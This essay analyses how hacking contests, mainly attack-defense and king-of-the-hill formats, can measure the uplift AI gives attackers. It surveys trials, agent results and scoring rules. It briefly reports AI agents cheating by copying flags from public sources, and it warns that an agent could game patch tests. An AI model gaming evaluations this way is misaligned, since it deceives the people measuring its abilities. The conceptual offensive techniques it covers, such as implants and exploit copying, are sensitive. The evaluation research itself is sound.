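# Attack-Defense and King-of-the-Hill Hacking Contests as Tests of AI Uplift

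## Hacking contests and the measurement of AI uplift

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a hacking competition in which the organizers hide a secret string, the flag, where only a working attack can reach it, and a team proves success by submitting the flag. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counted 192 online CTFs on the public calendar CTFtime between January and August 2025. Students and professionals use them for training and sport. Researchers now use them to test how well AI systems can hack, because the targets sit in a closed environment, where an attack harms nobody, and a submitted flag is either right or wrong.

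Most contests are puzzle-style, which players often call "Jeopardy-style". Every team gets the same list of separate challenges, which do not change while players work on them. Each comes with a description, some files and perhaps a small server to probe. A player might receive a scrambled file and the faulty program that scrambled it, then recover the text to find the flag. Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a typical example on a university campus, reported in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). Teams had 24 hours to solve 17 new challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each.

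In an attack-defense contest, each team runs the same vulnerable services, which are programs on a networked machine. Each team must protect its own services and keep them working, and may attack those of the other teams. For example, eight teams might each run an identical copy of a small web shop. If one team discovers that the search box leaks the customer database, it can steal flags from the seven rival shops. It also has to repair its own search box before another team notices the flaw, and customers must still be able to search. Teams earn points for both attack and defense, which Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) stress in *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* when they contrast the format with static puzzles.

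In a king-of-the-hill contest, every team tries to take and keep control of one shared machine. Suppose the machine has a weak administrator password and a forgotten page for uploading files. One team guesses the password, takes control and changes the password. A second team then breaks in through the upload page and removes the first team's access. A team that breaks in quickly but cannot keep control scores few points.

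### Uplift, and what an agent does alone

Uplift is the change in what people achieve that access to an AI system causes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describe human uplift studies as measuring how far access shifts performance relative to a counterfactual, usually through a randomized controlled trial. The reasoning is the same as in a drug trial. Each participant has two possible scores, one with AI and one without, and the experimenter only ever sees one of them. If a coin flip decides who gets access, the control group can stand in for what the treated group would have done without it, and the estimate is a simple difference:

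uplift = average score of the treated − average score of the controls

Measured uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the term "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. The calculation assumes that one participant's access to AI does not affect another participant's score. This is reasonable when people solve puzzles separately, but it is a poor assumption when teams attack each other.

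Uplift is HA − H, where H is what people achieve unaided and HA is what they achieve with AI. Most published tests of AI hacking instead report A, which is what an agent achieves alone. An agent is an AI system that runs commands and pursues a goal over many steps with little human input. Readers may treat A as an estimate of HA, or at least as a lower bound on it, if they assume that a person with a tool should do no worse than the tool alone.

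In the campus contest, Tang and colleagues gave 41 players a chat assistant built on Anthropic's Claude models, and separately ran autonomous agents built on the same models against the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for under $100 in usage fees, which would have placed it second. The researchers attributed much of the difference between the agent and the human teams to how players used the assistant. Players typically pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this", and when that failed, the weaker ones asked again in the same conversation. Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their attempts with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. The agent's rank should be treated with caution because it was the best of twelve configurations and had up to three tries at each challenge. The contest also had no randomized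 group playing without the assistant, so it measures how the AI performed alone and gives an impression of how people performed with it, but provides no estimate of uplift.

### The RAND trial

A trial by the research institute RAND does provide an estimate of how much AI helps less skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, commissioned it. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026 and split them equally between a group with AI access and a group without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three attack chains (sequences of steps that make up a complete intrusion), which covered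 network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Aguirre and colleagues report that their completion estimates were generally not statistically significant across skill tiers and chains.

With only 157 participants, the trial's estimates are imprecise. For a rough calculation, suppose that half of the participants were novices, so that about 39 novices had access and 39 did not, and that completion rates were near one half. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.25/39 + 0.25/39), or about 0.11, and a 95% interval around 18 points runs from roughly −4 to 40. (The interval would be narrower if very few of the controls finished.) The 13-point gap between the two skill tiers'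 gains is even less certain, with a standard error of about 16 points under the same assumptions, so the trial only weakly suggests that novices gain more.

Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. When both completion rates are near zero, the difference between them is too, so it doesn't show that the assistance was worthless. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI access seems to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to get started, but not enough to finish.

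Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither figure was statistically significant. Both figures also compare only people who finished. If AI access changed who finished, the two groups of finishers are not comparable, even though participants were randomized. Half of the participants with access had a model decline to answer at some point, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, used by people who mostly did not know how to get around them. This is the right measure for judging a released product, but it is weaker evidence of what the underlying models could have contributed.

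### The same challenges, a few months later

In June 2026 RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in which Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The trial's participants, who had eight hours and a chatbot, almost never finished the harder challenges. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in mainly when a process hung.

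The follow-up had no participants and no control group, so it was not a second trial. It also changed the generation of the models at the same time as it moved from a chat window to an agent that types its own commands. RAND concludes that people without expertise can now carry out such attacks, but it infers this from how simple the prompts were, since the follow-up tested no novices. In one case, a model also took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about "piggy-back" attacks, but it also means that the run took less time and money than a fresh attack would have.

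Even with a generous allowance for all this, the result undermines the original measurement. The trial measured whether a user could solve the task with help. If an agent solves it from a plain instruction, nearly everyone in the treated group who can install the agent will finish, and the estimated uplift becomes the share of controls who fail. On the harder chains, that would be close to 100 percentage points. This figure would be correct and important, but it would be about the same for novices and professionals, and for this model and the next one, so it could no longer help to rank users or models.

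The more informative quantity is then HA − A, or what the user adds to the agent. On RAND's challenges, the user added little beyond restarting stuck processes. In the campus contest, the user's contribution varied widely. Strong players gave the assistant hypotheses and observations it would not otherwise have had, such as a suspicion that a server's slow replies were deliberate, while weak players followed its suggestions into dead ends. Human teams also solved a larger share of the reverse-engineering challenges (working out what a compiled program does without its source code) than the agents did on average. So people with some expertise can still add something on at least some tasks, and a test of uplift should leave them room to do it.

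RAND's challenges also have no live defender to repair the weakness while the attacker is studying it, evict the intruder, or strike back at the attacker's own machines. A novice who needs six hours of chat with an AI to break into a passive server might be locked out by an alert administrator after ten minutes. On the other hand, an AI agent's speed could matter more against an active defender than against a passive target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that offense-only tests also omit the counterbalancing uplift that AI gives defenders. They call for environments with active defenders, but warn that these are much more complex and expensive to build and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill. Attack-defense and king-of-the-hill contests already have live opponents, but as of October 2026, no published trial appears to have randomized AI access among human players in either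 format.

### Are puzzle-style contests exhausted?

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *Cybersecurity AI: The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag* that puzzle-style contests no longer work as tests of skill. They entered their agent, CAI, in five such contests during 2025 and concluded that the format had become "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". They argue that a fixed challenge with a fixed answer rewards speed and computing power, and that once several agents solve more than 85% of a contest's challenges, the scores no longer separate good agents from very good ones. They want attack-defense contests to become the new standard because a live opponent forces players to adapt.

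They also work for Alias Robotics, which sells subscriptions to the model behind CAI, and the paper devotes a good deal of space to that model's low price. Its headline claims lean on the agent's best position during each contest. The final positions, from the same paper, are less impressive:

| Contest (2025) | Field | Best rank while playing | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 teams | 6 | 21 |
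| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 22 | 859 |
| Dragos OT | over 1,200 teams | 1 | 6 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | 14 | 21 |
| NeuroGrid | 155 AI teams | 1 | 1 |

The team paused CAI early in several of these events, so its final ranks understate its performance in some of them, but not all. At Dragos, a contest about industrial control systems, CAI scored its last points after about 20 hours, and the team switched it off at 24. The claim that CAI is twenty times faster than humans is weaker still, because it rests on a single rival that took over 24 hours to reach a score CAI reached in 64 minutes. The paper first describes that rival as a competitor in the AI-only field at NeuroGrid, then presents the same comparison as one with human teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that a "last 5%" of challenges are hard to automate.

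In NeuroGrid, the one contest CAI won outright, human teams worked on the same challenges as the AI teams. One human team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. An earlier Help Net Security report, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), covers 958 human teams and 120 human-supervised AI teams. Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. Among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69, and three challenges went unsolved by any AI team. Teams chose whether to compete as human or AI teams, so these ratios do not measure uplift.

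Other live results are similar. Anthropic's *cyber competitions* describes a 2025 contest among technology companies in which Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour and stood fourth, then solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that five of the eight AI teams at the Hack The Box event ("AI vs Humans" in the table) solved 19 of 20 challenges, but 12% of the human teams solved all 20. These results are old for this field, and the NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 also predates the models in RAND's follow-up. More recently, an "AI hacker" placed 18th in the general division of the Codegate final in Seoul in July 2026, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), in the Korean outlet Newsway. One system's result in one contest is weak evidence about the most capable systems,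 but it counts against the idea that any competent agent now wins.

Crowding at the top of the scoreboard affects people too. In Hack The Box's annual benchmark contest, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026, even though the number of challenges had grown, according to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, but Hack The Box says its findings do not establish that AI caused the better results.

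Reused puzzles can also overstate an agent's ability because their solutions may be public. Lee and colleagues found that agents built on models that are now well out of date solved 14.4% of an established set of past challenges but only 6.3% of those in live contests. When they gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old set rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying the flag from a public source. Leaked solutions may therefore be part of the reason puzzles seem too easy to test AI, and new puzzles would avoid that problem.

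The claim of exhaustion seems too strong for contests among experts, where new and difficult puzzles still separated the best human team from the best AI team in the last direct comparison. It is much more plausible for trials with novices, where the better evidence comes from RAND, a nonprofit with no AI agent to sell. Harder puzzles would restore some room at the top of the scale, but they would still lack a defender and could recreate the trial's original problem, in which almost nobody finished with or without help.

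## How attack-defense games are played and scored

An attack-defense game runs in ticks, which are scoring rounds of fixed length. At the start of each tick, the organizers put a new flag into every team's copy of every service, so a team that has already broken into a rival's service must do so again to keep scoring. The organizers can also measure defense by recording which teams lost a flag in each tick.

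A program known as the gameserver runs the cycle. FAUST's *CTF Gameserver*, the open-source software behind the online contest FAUST CTF, has a controller that keeps time and decides which flags go where, and a submission server that takes in stolen flags. It also has a checker for each service, which is a script that places the flags and tests whether the service still works. In the web shop from the earlier example, which eight teams run, one tick might go like this:

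1. The checker opens a customer account at each of the eight shops, places an order and writes the new flag into the delivery note. It keeps the account's password.
2. Some time later the checker logs in with that password, reads the note back and tries a few ordinary functions, such as the search box. If the note has gone or the search no longer works, the shop fails the check.
3. A team that knows how to make the search box leak runs a script against its seven rivals and collects the delivery notes.
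4. The script sends the stolen flags to the submission server, which credits the team for every valid flag that is not its own.
5. Other teams, some of which have noticed the thefts, repair their shops. The repaired version goes live in this tick or the next.
6. The gameserver counts flags and checks, updates the scoreboard and starts again.

*Playing a CTF*, the guide to another academic contest, ENOWARS, explains that the checker uses each service as intended and differs from an attacker only in holding the right token (here, the password). The ENOWARS router also rewrites the sender's address on all game traffic, so that the checker and the other teams look alike. Otherwise, a team could answer only the checker and never lose a flag. Defenders therefore have to distinguish attacks from legitimate requests by what each request does. An AI assistant that reads logs quickly could plausibly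 help with this.

ENOWARS normally keeps the network between teams closed for the first hour so that players can start their machines and look for flaws. Teams have sometimes exploited the easiest flaws as soon as the network opened. An AI agent as fast as the one in RAND's follow-up could be most useful in that hour, because a team with an exploit ready for the first tick collects flags from every rival that has not yet noticed the flaw.

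### Who installs the patch

In many contests each team administers its own machine. iCTF (2021), one of the best-known attack-defense contests, required teams to host the machine themselves, with full administrator rights. FAUST CTF still works this way, according to its CTFtime listing for September 2026. A team can edit the service, restart it or restore a backup. If the team breaks the service, the checks fail and the team loses points.

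The finals of the contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, have used a different system. *A New Order for a New Era*, the 2018 rules by that year's organizers, Order of the Overflow, gave the organizers control of every service machine. Teams submitted patches, and the organizers deployed a patch only if tests showed that the service still worked. They withdrew any patch that failed later.

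The 2018 rules also limited, for most services, which files a team could change and how many bytes it could change in them. This was meant to prevent what the organizers called "superman defenses", in which a team wraps the whole program in a general-purpose shield that blocks any suspicious input, without learning where the flaw is. Such a shield takes far more bytes than correcting the flaw, which may take only a few, for example to make the program check the length of a search query before copying it. Under a tight limit, a working patch is therefore reasonably good evidence that somebody on the team, or some tool, located the flaw.

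The choice of system affects what a contest can show about AI help. When teams run their own machines, an assistant that is good at routine administration will raise the score, and an agent that deletes the database will lower it. When organizers test patches before deploying them, a wrong patch only loses the team time. A model that submits ten broken patches and then a good one could score almost the same as a model that succeeds on its first try, although the first model might have caused ten outages on a real company's server. A trial under DEF CON's system would therefore need to record rejected patches separately.

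Teams can also game the tests. By 2021 the organizers were checking deployed patches by hand and threatened to disqualify any team whose patch passed the tests but brought down its own service (Order of the Overflow, *DC CTF 2021 Finals*, 2021). An AI agent that optimizes for passing the tests might produce such a patch without anyone intending it.

### Copying an attack from the wire

An exploit has to cross the network to reach its victim, so the victim can record it. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), an account by a player whose team came eighth out of twelve, describes the team's software, which recorded incoming traffic and labeled every connection through which a flag had left. Attacking the first stage of one service, a virtual jukebox, required knowledge of audio modulation that nobody on the team had, but the players collected flags by replaying a rival's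 recorded exploit against other teams. The second stage was harder to copy. The players had located a memory flaw but could not trigger it themselves. A rival's captured audio file did trigger it, and they built their own exploit around it.

Teams also reveal information through their patches. At DEF CON any team can download and install another's patch, so some teams hide back doors in their patches to break into teams that copy them. Many teams also disguise their attack traffic.

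Organizers have tried several ways of controlling this. In 2018 they released a service's traffic only after several teams had exploited it heavily or play had settled down, because they wanted teams to spend less time copying. In 2021 they let the attacker choose whether the victim would see the traffic. Each service had a second, "stealth" port whose traffic the organizers did not show to the victim, but a flag stolen through it earned half a point instead of a full one.

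A flag stolen with a copied exploit counts as much as one stolen with an original exploit. An AI assistant that explains captured traffic could therefore raise a weak team's score considerably without helping it find any vulnerabilities. This would still be uplift, and it would be useful to defenders, who also have to work out what an intruder did in real incidents. But evaluators can't tell from the final score alone whether the AI helped a team discover vulnerabilities or copy exploits. Copying also means that a control team may use an exploit that a treated team's AI wrote, which shrinks the measured difference between them.

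### The DEF CON rule of 2018

Under the 2018 rules a team's score has three parts. Attack points *a* count the flags it has stolen. Defense points *d* count the ticks, summed over services, in which somebody successfully exploited a service and the team's own copy held. King-of-the-hill points *k* come from separate challenges. Each part is a fraction of the best total that any team achieved in it, written *M* here:

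score = 40 × a/Mₐ + 40 × d/M_d + 20 × k/M_k

The formula does not include uptime because the organizers keep broken patches off the machines. The 2021 finals kept the same structure, with weights of 35, 35 and 30.

Order of the Overflow's *Final scores* lists the points from the 2019 finals, which used the same weights on a scale of 1,000. Plaid Parliament of Pwning stole 1,442 flags and earned 213 defense points, the most in both categories, so it received the full 400 points for each. It also earned 664 king-of-the-hill points, compared with the highest score of 769, which added 173 points and brought its total to 973. The runner-up scored 772.

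To see how the rule works, suppose four teams play a smaller game of 100 ticks, with one service and no king-of-the-hill challenge. From tick 51, Team A has an exploit that works on all the other teams, and no team ever exploits Team A. Team D runs a patched service from tick 61, but Teams B and C never patch theirs.

- From tick 51 to tick 60, A steals three flags per tick, and from tick 61 to tick 100 it steals two, which makes 30 + 80 = 110 attack points.
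- A's own service holds in all 50 ticks in which an exploit succeeds somewhere, so A has 50 defense points. D's service holds in the last 40 of them, so D has 40.
- A leads both categories and scores 40 + 40 = 80. D scores 40 × 40/50 = 32. B and C score 0.

D earned its 32 points only because A attacked. If A had found nothing, D would have scored zero with the same patch at the same time. D also gains nothing by patching long before an attack. Patching at any tick from 1 to 50 would have given it the same 50 defense points and a score of 40. An AI tool that patches within minutes would therefore score no higher than a competent person who takes all morning, provided that no rival attacks before the afternoon.

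Suppose AI helps A get the exploit at tick 26 instead of tick 51. A then steals 185 flags, 68% more than before, and has 75 defense points. Its score stays at 80 because it was already the best team in both categories. D plays exactly as before, but its score falls from 32 to 21.3 because its 40 defense points are now measured against A's 75. Comparing A's final scores with and without AI would therefore show no uplift, while comparing A with D would show a wider gap that came entirely from D's loss. The raw counts of flags and defended ticks don't have this defect, so a trial should always report them.

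In the same example, if B copies A's exploit and replays it from tick 71 onward, it can steal one flag per tick from C, since A and D are safe. B collects 30 flags and scores 10.9 without having found the flaw or repaired its own service.

*NCX ROE*, the rules of a student exercise, divides the score into three equal parts and scales each to the best team, as DEF CON does. Some finals have also limited how much a team can score from one service. In 2020 the DEF CON organizers retired a service once any team had stolen 600 flags from it. A team that steals one flag from each of 15 rivals every tick reaches 600 in 40 ticks. After that, a faster exploit earns nothing more and slower teams can no longer catch up on that service.

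The DEF CON format probably rewards AI agents for working in parallel. In *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal, 2025* (2025), a bid to run the contest, the Overseers Collective, a group of experienced players, complains that teams now split into independent groups, one for each service, so more people means more points, and teams merge to gain members. If headcount matters that much, a small team with a dozen competent agents might gain more from AI than a large team whose members already cover every service. The proposal argues from experience and offers no data on team size and rank.

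### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held an attack-defense final among seven autonomous machines, with no human players. Its organizers had to write a scoring rule that a computer could apply and that other computers would try to exploit. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, give the formula. For each service and each of 96 rounds, a machine's score was

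score = availability × security × evaluation

and the organizers added these up over all services and rounds. The three terms had the following values:

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two figures, one for the share of functional tests that the service passed and one for how much slower, larger or hungrier for memory it had become. An increase in resource use of up to 5% cost nothing.
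- Security was 2 if no rival had proved a vulnerability in the machine's version of the service that round, and 1 if any rival had.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the machine had successfully attacked.

A machine that did nothing scored 2 out of a possible 4 per round on a service that nobody attacked, and 1 on a service that somebody did. Because the terms multiply, a broken service scored zero however good the machine's attacks were, and an exploit was worth twice as much to a machine whose own defense held. An exploit that worked against only one of the six rivals raised the evaluation term by a sixth. The rule would reward AI help that produces reliable exploits and careful patches. It would give little credit for help that reduces the number of successful attackers from six to one, since one is enough to halve the security term.

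A machine that replaced a service lost a full round of availability on it, because the organizers wanted to imitate the harm done by downtime. If nobody attacked the service, installing a patch lost the machine 2 points. Rivals proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 services, so most patches protected against attacks that never came. Suppose that a machine waits until it detects an attack and has then lost one point per round for *n* rounds, plus 2 for the replacement. With a 24% chance of being attacked, it loses 0.24 × (n + 2) points on average by waiting, compared with a certain 2 by patching in advance. Waiting loses fewer points unless the machine needs more than about six rounds to detect the attack. Price and colleagues also conclude that patching only in response to an attack would have scored higher, although one machine replaced all but three of its services and another replaced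 half, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

So a machine that could write a perfect patch for every service would have done worse by patching them all than by leaving most alone, and its score would not have reflected much of its skill. The qualifying round avoided this problem because the organizers ran their own reference attacks against each replacement program. Price and colleagues suggest that such attacks in the final might have given the machines more reason to patch and made their patching easier to see. A trial of AI-assisted defense could have its organizers launch known attacks at set times so that good defenders have attacks to stop.

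The machines' programmers also found ways to score that the organizers had not wanted. One team's exploits ended in an infinite loop, which used up the victim's processor and could slow its other services. Another team planted an obvious flaw that was unreachable on the competition hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. The organizers had padded the small programs with useless data and computation to soften the effect of the performance limits. Teams could strip out the padding and use the freed capacity for general-purpose shields of the kind that DEF CON later tried to prevent with its byte limit. Price and colleagues sum up their approach with the maxim "you get what you measure". Current AI agents are far more flexible than the machines of 2016, so if a trial scored them with a formula of this kind, some of the measured gain would probably come from gaps in the formula.

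### Rules that count uptime

Most student contests include uptime in the score, often under the name SLA, for service-level agreement. ENOWARS awards points for attack and defense and measures uptime by whether the checker can retrieve its flags. CBSCTF awards no defense points. It multiplies each team's running total for each service by the percentage of time that the service was up, so a team with 50% uptime keeps half of its points. It also awards more for a stolen flag when the victim is further ahead of the thief, so the same AI-written exploit earns different amounts for a weak team and a strong one.

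DEF CON once had an uptime penalty too. Under LegitBS's *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013), a team lost 19 flags in any round in which somebody exploited its service, and the attackers split them. It lost the same number if the service failed a check, and those flags went to the teams whose service was up. The Overseers Collective's proposal goes further. It gives a team one point per round for each opponent it successfully attacks and one for each opponent that fails to exploit it, but the team loses all its defense points for the round if it fails a check.

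The four-team game produces quite different scores under these rules. In the table, every service passes its checks, except that D's service is down for one round under the Cyber Grand Challenge rule while it is patched. The 2013 figures also depend on no team running out of flags to lose.

| Team | DEF CON 2018 | DEF CON 2013 | Cyber Grand Challenge final | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attacks from tick 51 | 80 | +2,090 | 273 | 410 |
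| D, patched from tick 61 | 32 | −190 | 189 | 290 |
| B and C, each | 0 | −950 | 150 | 250 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the gaps between scores differ. B and C, which did nothing, have no points under the 2018 rule and 61% of the leader's score under the 2025 proposal. Whether AI "doubled the score" would therefore depend as much on the scoring rule as on the AI.

The rules differ more sharply on bad patches. Suppose that D's patch stops the theft but breaks the shop from tick 61 onward. In 2018 the organizers would have refused to install it, and D would have scored 0, like B and C. In 2013 D would have lost 950 flags, as many as each team that never patched. It would have ended with 109 points in the Cyber Grand Challenge and 170 under the proposal, well below the teams that did nothing. The Cyber Grand Challenge and proposed rules are better for testing whether people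 using AI can be trusted to repair live systems. The 2018 rule is better for testing whether they can understand and fix flaws, where a crash would be a distraction.

An experimenter can score the same game with several formulas, because the gameserver records every theft and check. Order of the Overflow found a bug in its scoring during the 2018 finals and recomputed the scores from the unchanged record. The top six teams kept their places, and some of the others moved. *Scoring Issues, Part 1* (Trolldemorted, 2019) describes a worse error at ENOWARS in 2019. A missing filter in the database queries made every stolen flag count for every service, and the organizers recalculated the points afterward. Rescoring could not, however, undo choices that players made because of the rule they had been told about, such as leaving a service unpatched.

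### Attack, hold back or patch

A team that finds a flaw must decide what to do with it. Using it earns points but may show the victim how the attack works. The team can also save it for later, or patch its own service, which at DEF CON reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the patch. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, turn this into a mathematical game. Two players move in rounds, and whatever one gains the other loses. Neither knows for certain whether the other has found the flaw. Four abilities describe each player:

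- the probability *p* of discovering the flaw in a given round
- the probability *q* of recovering an exploit from an attack and firing it back, which Bao and colleagues call "ricochet"
- the speed at which the player patches its machines
- the number of rounds *δ* the player needs to turn an opponent's patch into an exploit.

Each round, the opponent discovers the flaw with probability p. If the player attacks, the opponent may also copy the attack, with probability q, which raises the chance of learning of the flaw that round to p + q − pq. A patch makes the flaw public, and the opponent will have an exploit within δ rounds to use on anything still unpatched.

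A simplified example with invented numbers shows how copying can reduce an exploit's value. Suppose ten rounds remain, a successful attack earns one point per round, and the opponent has a 5% chance per round of finding the flaw independently. Neither side patches, and once both know the flaw, their attacks cancel out. If the opponent cannot copy attacks, attacking in every round earns 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … over ten rounds, or about 8.0 points. If the opponent copies an attack with probability 0.5, the chance that the flaw stays secret through a round drops to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the total drops to 1.9 points. Using DEF CON's stealth port would halve the points per round but prevent copying, for a total of about 4.0. It is the better choice whenever the opponent's chance of copying is above roughly one in five.

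In this version, a player never gains by delaying an attack, because the attack earns no more later and the opponent may find the flaw in the meantime. Delaying can help if attacks become more valuable, as they might under CBSCTF's rule when a rival builds up a lead.

Bao and colleagues find that when players can copy attacks, learn from patches and act more than once, attacking is not always the best choice for the first player to discover a flaw. Earlier models had concluded that it was. In some situations the best plan is to patch first and attack a few rounds later. This suits a player who can patch its own machines before the opponent has finished either a patch or an exploit. In other situations both players do best to disclose the flaw and patch. Once one player has disclosed the flaw, the other should attack as soon as it can, because the attack no longer reveals anything. To deter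 an attack, a player has to be quick at both copying attacks and patching, because an opponent may still attack a player who is quick at only one.

After the Cyber Grand Challenge, they also applied the model to it and estimated that the third-placed team, Shellphish, would have finished much better with the recommended strategy. The model has two players who know each other's abilities, whereas a DEF CON final has a dozen or more teams that have to guess. The model also treats finding a flaw and having a working exploit as the same thing, and AI may well help with one more than the other. I would not rely on its exact recommendations, but the four abilities are a helpful way to sort what AI could change.

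AI help with discovery raises *p* and gives a team more flaws to exploit. AI help with reading traffic raises *q*. A team gains flags if it alone has a good copying tool, but if every team has one, the main effect is that original discoveries lose most of their value, as in the drop from 8.0 points to 1.9. Skilled researchers could then score lower with AI in the game than without it, even though the AI had not made them worse at research.

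### What contests allow

Organizers disagree about whether players may use AI. During the 2025 DEF CON finals, the team Blue Water used an autonomous agent to win LiveCTF, a side tournament of one-on-one speed challenges. The agent solved the challenges in three of the team's five matches by itself, and in one of them the human player kept working after the agent had submitted the flag. Some players felt this bordered on cheating, but it broke no rule, according to SRLabs. The organizers of those finals have since stepped down, and no AI policy for the 2026 finals appears to be public. A separate patching contest at the 2026 convention encouraged players to use AI to find and fix flaws, according to OWASP's *The Fine Print*.

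LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids generative AI in any form, including code completion. The contest's organizers argue that the best way to win is now to tune an agent rather than learn a subject, and that beginners get discouraged when their peers solve a challenge with one prompt.

A contest that allows AI agents has no ready-made control group, because any team may already be using them, and the strongest teams are perhaps the most likely to. Banning agents creates a control group but leaves no teams with agents to compare it with. A trial would need organizers willing to enforce two sets of rules in the same game, and players willing to accept that their opponents may have help that they do not.

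## How king-of-the-hill games are played and scored

King-of-the-hill is the name for three different kinds of game. On the training website TryHackMe and in the conference game NetKotH, players compete to control single machines. At the University of Maryland in 2018, student teams competed to control a whole network and had to keep services running on every machine they took. At DEF CON, teams submit solutions to a problem and the organizers rank the solutions, so no one has to control a machine.

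### One contested machine

Suppose ten players each receive the address of the same machine, which hosts a small website. One of them scans it for running services and finds a forgotten page for uploading files. She uploads a short program through it and gets a command line, but only with the limited rights of the web server. She then finds a backup script that any user can edit but that runs with full administrative rights ("root access"). She adds a line to the script, and when it runs a minute later, she gets root access and writes her name in the file that the scoring program reads.

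Now she has to keep control of the machine. She makes the upload page reject anything but images and stops other users from editing the backup script. Another player has already logged in with a weak password she had overlooked, so she ends his session and changes the password. But he has left a back door, a hidden program that lets him in again, and five minutes later he replaces her name with his own. To get back in, she needs her own back door or a security hole he has not closed.

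Blackout's *King of the hill overview* describes TryHackMe's version, in which up to ten players compete for 60 minutes. A player earns 10 points for each full minute as "king", plus points for flags hidden inside the machine. If one player holds the machine for 50 seconds of a minute and another holds it for the other 10, neither earns the 10 points. Two well-matched players who keep evicting each other could therefore both finish with very few points, even though each had root access for half the game.

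NetKotH, a free kit that runs on an ordinary laptop, has looser rules. A scoring program checks each machine once a minute and gives one point to the first team name it finds. A team only needs a way to put its name where the program looks, not full control of the machine. A script that wrote the team's name a second before each check could collect every point, even if a rival held the machine for the other 59 seconds. Panoply, a contest in which teams claim shared services, makes this trick harder by checking at random intervals, according to CAE Community's *Cyber Panoply*. It also gives the owner points only if the service works.

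Other organizers can set up timed ownership with CTFd's *King of the Hill*, a module for a widely used contest platform. They choose how often it checks who controls the machine and how many points each check is worth. The module's monitoring program can also test the machine's health, but the default test always passes, so organizers who care about uptime have to write their own.

TryHackMe forbids scripts that automatically hack or harden the machine, so an AI agent could not enter. A player who asked a chatbot for advice but typed every command personally might be allowed, though the rules do not cover that case. NetKotH has no such ban, and its hosts may add or drop rules as they like, so it is the easier starting point for a trial with agents.

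### A network that the holder must run

In *King of the Hill* (2018), Bock, Hughey and Levin describe a contest they built for a course on penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The machines were on several partly connected networks, so a team could reach most machines only by taking over one and attacking the next from there, a technique called pivoting.

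Every two minutes, a scoring program gave the holder of each machine one point if the machine responded and one more for each critical service that worked. Most of these services had flaws. The holder could leave a flawed service running and risk losing the machine, switch it off and lose the point, or spend time patching it. Students often left EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw, unpatched because the repair took a long time or required a restart, and the machine would have earned no points in the meantime.

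Two weeks before the contest, each team received a private copy of the entire network to study. Each student also wrote an implant (a hidden program for getting back into a machine), and the organizers installed it in advance on a machine of the student's choice.

The first run lasted three hours and had four teams of four or five students. A team needed only ordinary user rights to claim a machine, so several teams were often inside the same one at once. Bock and colleagues call the result a "race to root", because the first team with full control could throw the others out. Root access was not always enough to do this. One implant had altered the commands for listing and deleting files, and even students with root access could not remove it. On several of the machines that linked two networks, no team evicted its rivals permanently, and every such machine changed hands at least twice. However,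 two of the four teams never lost any of the machines deep inside their own starting networks.

The green team claimed many machines early and took a large lead, but could not defend them all. The red team had strong implants and control of the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on the Windows machines. Near the end, it used the domain controller to take most of the contested machines and won the game.

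The scoring rule favored this kind of late success because a slowly growing multiplier made each check worth more than the one before. Bock and colleagues do not say how fast it grew. If it had grown by 1% per check, the last half hour of the game would have been worth about twice as much as the first. Under such a rule, an AI tool that only sped up the initial break-in would help a team's score less than if all checks were worth the same, and one that helped the team keep its machines would help more.

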